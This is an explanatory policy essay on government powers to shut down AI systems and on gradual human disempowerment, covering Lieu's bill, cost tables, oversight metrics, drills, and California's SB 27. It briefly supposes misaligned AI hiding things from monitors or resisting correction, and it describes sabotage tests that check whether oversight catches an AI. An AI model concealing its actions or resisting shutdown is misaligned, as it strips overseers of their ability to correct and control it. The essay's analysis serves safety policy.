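Averages can also mislead when one possible outcome is ruin. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more than they get back. Similarly, a government may reasonably accept a shutdown that would, on average, do slightly more harm than it prevents. The same reasoning can count against a shutdown, since a long power cut could itself be ruinous.

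### What money leaves out

The economic estimates for the Iberian blackout did not count the people who died. If a death is valued at €3 million, 167 deaths add about €500 million, more than CaixaBank's estimate of the lost spending. The figure would be lower if many of those people would have died within days anyway, and some people reject putting a price on a life. Officials can avoid that dispute by listing expected deaths separately from the economic losses.

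National totals also don't show how the losses are distributed. The Iranian chamber official said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses could lose their jobs, and that few of them had insurance. A loss of 4 percent of national output is bearable if everyone loses a little, but a woman whose only income comes from selling clothes online could lose all of it. A government that can order a shutdown could also promise to compensate such people, so that it would bear more of the cost of a mistake.

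Some losses have no market price. During the shutdown, most Iranians could not use foreign news to check their government's account of the war, and estimates of lost sales leave that out. *H* has the same problem. An AI disaster that left people well fed but unable to change their government might barely reduce economic output, so under the rule it would count as almost harmless.

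## Can shutdown powers prevent a gradual loss of control?

A gradual loss of control might never lead to a shutdown order, because to issue one, officials have to name a system and point to something it has done. When people lose influence gradually, thousands of systems each take over a little of their work, and most of them do it well. No single system is to blame, and the emergency has no clear start.

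*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that off switches in general become harder to use when a problem develops slowly, has many contributors, or involves services people cannot do without.

### The argument applied to the US bill

Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives allows an order after any of four kinds of incident. Two of them clearly don't apply when, for example, a benefits office has handed its decisions to an AI system that does its job. The system isn't concealing anything from its monitors, and it isn't resisting a shutdown instruction because nobody has given one.

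The bill's damage threshold could cover some slow harms because the bill doesn't say how quickly the damage must occur. If the system underpaid 500,000 people by $20 a month, their losses would reach $100 million after ten months. But the threshold applies only to conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and a ministry that bought the system to save money might have intended something close to these underpayments.

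The bill also allows an order if a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Christiano's imaginary police force, which reduces complaints by intimidating people, might qualify. An official could argue that the force wanted better policing and that its AI pursued something else. But if courts accepted this argument, the condition would cover almost any badly chosen target, and officials could shut down nearly any system they disliked.

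A shutdown order would also apply to only one company. Suppose 30 banks use five AI models to decide 60 percent of a country's loans. Officials would know exactly where the models run, unlike with an escaped agent. But if they switched one off, the banks using it would move to the other four, and AI would still decide 60 percent of the loans.

The argument therefore holds for AI that does what people tell it to. It is weaker if Davidson is right that the convincing stories of gradual loss of control mostly involve misaligned AI. Such systems would probably hide something or resist correction at some point, and officials could then act. Even so, the developer would repair the fault and the benefits office would switch the system back on, perhaps trusting it more than before.

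### How dependence could make the power unusable

A government could also have a valid reason to order a shutdown but find it too expensive. The table below describes an imaginary country where AI does more work each year, and people need longer to take that work back because fewer of them know how to do it. The cost of a shutdown is the monthly value of the work multiplied by the number of months people need to take it back. Following the break-even rule, the last column divides that cost by the harm a shutdown would avert.

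| Year | AI's work per month | Months for people to take over | Cost of shutdown | Harm averted | Chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 2 | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2 percent |
| 5 | $5 billion | 4 | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10 percent |
| 10 | $10 billion | 12 | $120 billion | $300 billion | 40 percent |
| 15 | $15 billion | 30 | $450 billion | $400 billion | None |

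By year 15, a shutdown would cost more than the disaster, so officials would not order one even if they were certain the disaster would happen. The table somewhat overstates the cost of a shutdown, because people would gradually take the work back. Halving every shutdown cost lowers the last figure to 56 percent, but officials are still unlikely to be that certain.

Several papers explain why the number of months might grow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which people who rely on AI lose skills and so rely on it more, until going back becomes practically impossible. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that the loop starts inside institutions, which come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and remove it.

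People may also refuse to shut down an AI system even when they could bear the consequences. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method engineers use to study accidents, notes that leaders who have staked money and reputation on an AI project may not admit that it has a problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects lobbying by AI companies and growing dependence on AI to reinforce each other. He rates the dependence as difficult to reverse but the companies' influence as reversible.

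The table assumes that officials switch off all the country's AI. Pausing one model causes little disruption as long as others can do its work, but as the example of the banks shows, it also does little to prevent a gradual loss of control. The same problem limits what companies can do to prepare. Gartner's *First Take*, the consultancy's response to Lieu's bill, advises companies to design their systems so that business processes survive if an AI supplier has to go offline. Following this advice makes a company less dependent on any one supplier but doesn't reduce its dependence on AI.

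### Triggers based on slow indicators

One reply is that a law can let regulators act before an incident. A proposed California ballot measure, which the California Secretary of State described in a press release, would require large AI companies to notify a new state commission before expanding what their systems can do, and the commission could limit the expansion. The companies' safety plans would have to cover job losses and loss of human control.

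A legislature could also track a measure such as the share of AI decisions that people can review. Suppose an agency's AI makes 100,000 decisions a month. The agency has 50 reviewers, who each work 140 hours a month and need 20 minutes per decision, so they can check 21,000, or 21 percent. If the AI's workload rises to 400,000 decisions and the staff stays the same, the share falls to about 5 percent. The law could forbid the agency from giving AI any new tasks once the share drops below 10 percent. This limit would be wiser than a shutdown, which would leave 50 reviewers to make 400,000 decisions a month.

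Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking something similar inside AI companies: the gap between how much oversight automated research needs and how much it gets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody knows what value of such a metric would be too high. It would instead let development continue only while the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building, though somebody would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

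Agencies could cheat by telling reviewers to click "approve" without reading. Chan and colleagues suggest a test that would expose this. A company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether the usual oversight detects it. The benefits agency could likewise plant 100 wrong decisions among the real ones. If its reviewers caught only 12, the review would be mostly a formality.

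Making a government obey its own threshold is harder. Members of the European Union agreed in the 1990s to keep annual budget deficits below 3 percent of economic output. France and Germany broke the limit for several years running, and in November 2003 EU finance ministers declined to move toward penalties. A country deeply dependent on AI would have at least as much reason to exempt itself from its threshold. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also asks whether a society that has become worse at establishing facts could recognize a gradual loss of control and coordinate a response.

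Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. An early threshold will sometimes block useful automation, but the harm is fairly small when the limit applies to one agency and an outside auditor enforces it. A national limit that ministers must enforce against themselves is much less likely to hold.

### Shutdown as bargaining power

The threat of a shutdown might also put pressure on a company, even if the government never carries it out. Suppose one company supplies all the AI in the table and refuses to let officials inspect it, and the government thinks an inspection is worth $5 billion to the country. The company has to take a shutdown threat seriously in year 1, when a shutdown would cost $2 billion, but by year 5 it would cost $20 billion, and the company can guess that the government is bluffing.

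If several companies could do the work, a government's threat against any one of them would remain believable for longer. Governments can therefore protect their bargaining power by making sure they can change suppliers quickly.

But the supplier can also stop its service. By year 15, a company that supplied all the country's AI could threaten to withdraw, which would cause a $450 billion loss. It might win most disputes without mentioning this. Dependence shifts bargaining power toward the company, regardless of who has the legal right to order a shutdown.

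The threat of shutdown also works only against a specific target. It can make a company open its systems to inspectors, but it can't stop thousands of firms from replacing their staff because their competitors have done so. The threat also gives power to the government, which helps citizens only if they can still influence the government.

A country could give more people the power to order a shutdown, for example by letting any one of ten judges, ministers and opposition leaders do so. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of ordering one wrongly, the country would face about a 10 percent chance of a mistaken shutdown each year. Requiring two of them to agree would make mistakes rarer, but it would also weaken each person's threat to order a shutdown.

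### Drills

Regular practice is the most workable of the three replies because it reduces the cost that makes a shutdown unusable. If drills kept the time people need to take over at two months, a shutdown in year 15 would cost $30 billion instead of $450 billion, and a 7.5 percent chance of disaster would justify it. Aviation offers a precedent in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 call for airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble.

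Drills can keep staff skilled, but they can't replace staff who have left. An airliner still carries two pilots, whereas a benefits agency might have only 50 officers left to do the work of 1,000. Drills also can't preserve skills that nobody ever had, such as running a power market that AI designed. And they don't give the state a reason to listen to its citizens, because a government that could manage without AI for two months might still get most of its revenue from AI firms the rest of the time.

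### Whether emergency powers could speed up disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. Redistributing AI profits, for example, makes people more dependent on the state. A shutdown power could have a similar effect. The state would be better protected against AI companies, while citizens who work, bank and read the news through AI would depend on officials not to cut them off.

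Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that officials identify as a risk, including a risk of breaking the service's own terms. An emergency order could require such suspensions only after an incident and in proportion to it. But once companies have this ability, a later government could seek to use it more widely.

American law already gives presidents many emergency powers. In Davis Vanguard's *Legal Scholar Warns Government Shutdown Could Lead to Authoritarian Takeover* (2025), about a lapse in government funding, the legal scholar Austin Sarat says that the president alone can decide to declare a national emergency, and that doing so makes more than 100 special provisions available. Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025) argues that presidents put pressure on companies and speech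 mostly through standby powers like these, rather than through new laws.

The same shutdown power would become more dangerous as the state needed people less, because people would have fewer ways to resist its abuse. A legislature could respond by making the shutdown law itself expire every few years, so that each new parliament had to decide whether the power was still safe to grant.

The bill would also exempt AI that a government builds for its own use, such as a police surveillance system, because it covers only companies that offer their systems to others. To protect people from a state that no longer needs them, a court or legislature would need the power to switch off the government's systems as well.

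Shutdown power could be abused even if governments had none of it, because AI companies can already cut off whomever they like and answer mainly to their owners. The danger of abuse is a good reason to keep a public power narrow and put part of it outside the executive's control, but it is a weak reason to leave all shutdown power with the companies.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours agrees that the best interventions are unclear. Much of what the paper proposes is therefore measurement and research, including work on how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

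One proposed measure of gradual loss of control is AI's share of national income, counted separately from labor and capital. Others are the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become, since people can't influence laws they can't understand. Statistical offices could collect most of this data if companies had to report it.

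Researchers have begun by studying individuals. *Who's in Charge?* found that chatbots wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and that users appeared to follow them word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time in the feedback data, though the researchers could not say why. A government can learn little from these findings about loss of control in its ministries or banks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking the same systems over time, because armed forces might otherwise notice a loss of control only after they had given up their authority.

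Competition is less of an obstacle to measurement than to the other remedies because counting AI decisions costs companies little. But companies would have reason to report AI decisions as human ones, particularly if a high count led to a limit.

### Limiting delegation

Legislatures could require a person to make critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the forbidden use of AI, the more companies gain by getting around the rule, for instance by paying someone to sign whatever the AI proposes.

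Countries would face the same pressure. If limits on AI reduced a country's annual growth from 5 percent to 3 percent, after 20 years its economy would be about a third smaller than that of a rival that started at the same size and had no limits. The paper warns that the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. But the cost depends on what the limits cover. Requiring people to decide criminal sentences and give any orders to use force would probably cost far less than banning AI from accounting, and it would protect some of the most important human checks on the state.

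Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence directly, for example through AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. Competition would favor this remedy because people with good delegates would have an advantage over people without them. However, the delegates would have to be loyal, and people would still be relying on AI, which is the risk the delegates are meant to reduce.

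### Requiring reversibility

A reversibility rule would let people delegate any amount of work to AI, provided they could take it back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they would need to keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. For example, before handing benefit claims to AI, an agency might have to show an auditor that people could resume the work within three months, and show it again every year.

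Public buyers could write this into their contracts, and regulators could require it of banks and utilities. The European rules that require banks to register their technology suppliers also require them to plan how they would leave a critical supplier. These plans usually involve moving to another supplier, so a rule against disempowerment would have to cover whether people could take over the work.

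The staff and records would cost money every year, so a company that skipped them could charge less. A regulator can prevent this in its own market by applying the rule to every competitor, including importers. Public services are the easiest place to begin because a benefits office doesn't lose customers to a cheaper one abroad.

### Slowing AI that develops AI

The remedies above would take years to put in place, and AI that improves itself could outpace them. On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on frontier AI research and require them to wait before using a new model to automate that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Both rules would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify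 the share or the length of the wait.

Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope that it could buy a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. They also list ways around it:

- Models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer are exempt, so a company could automate its research with smaller ones.
- A start-up could do the research with a large developer's model and pass on the results.
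- Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks would begin only in October 2028.

The exemption matters more the faster training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After a six-month wait, a new model just under the limit could therefore match an older one that took about 1.7 to 7.7 times as much computing power. A company would gain little from using the exemption at the low end of that range but could avoid much of the delay at the high end.

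California's rules would bind the state's largest developers equally, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. But Congress could override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state rules on developing AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

Companies in other countries would also be free to continue. Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models start building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning revenue. That is a reason for someone other than the companies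 to set the terms, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Barnett thinks rival states would accept a long slowdown only if they could inspect each other's data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, although software is easier to copy than missiles.

A slowdown would leave today's models running. Barnett sees this as an advantage, because people will more readily accept a limit that takes nothing away from them. It also means companies and ministries could spend the extra year handing more of their work to the AI they already have.
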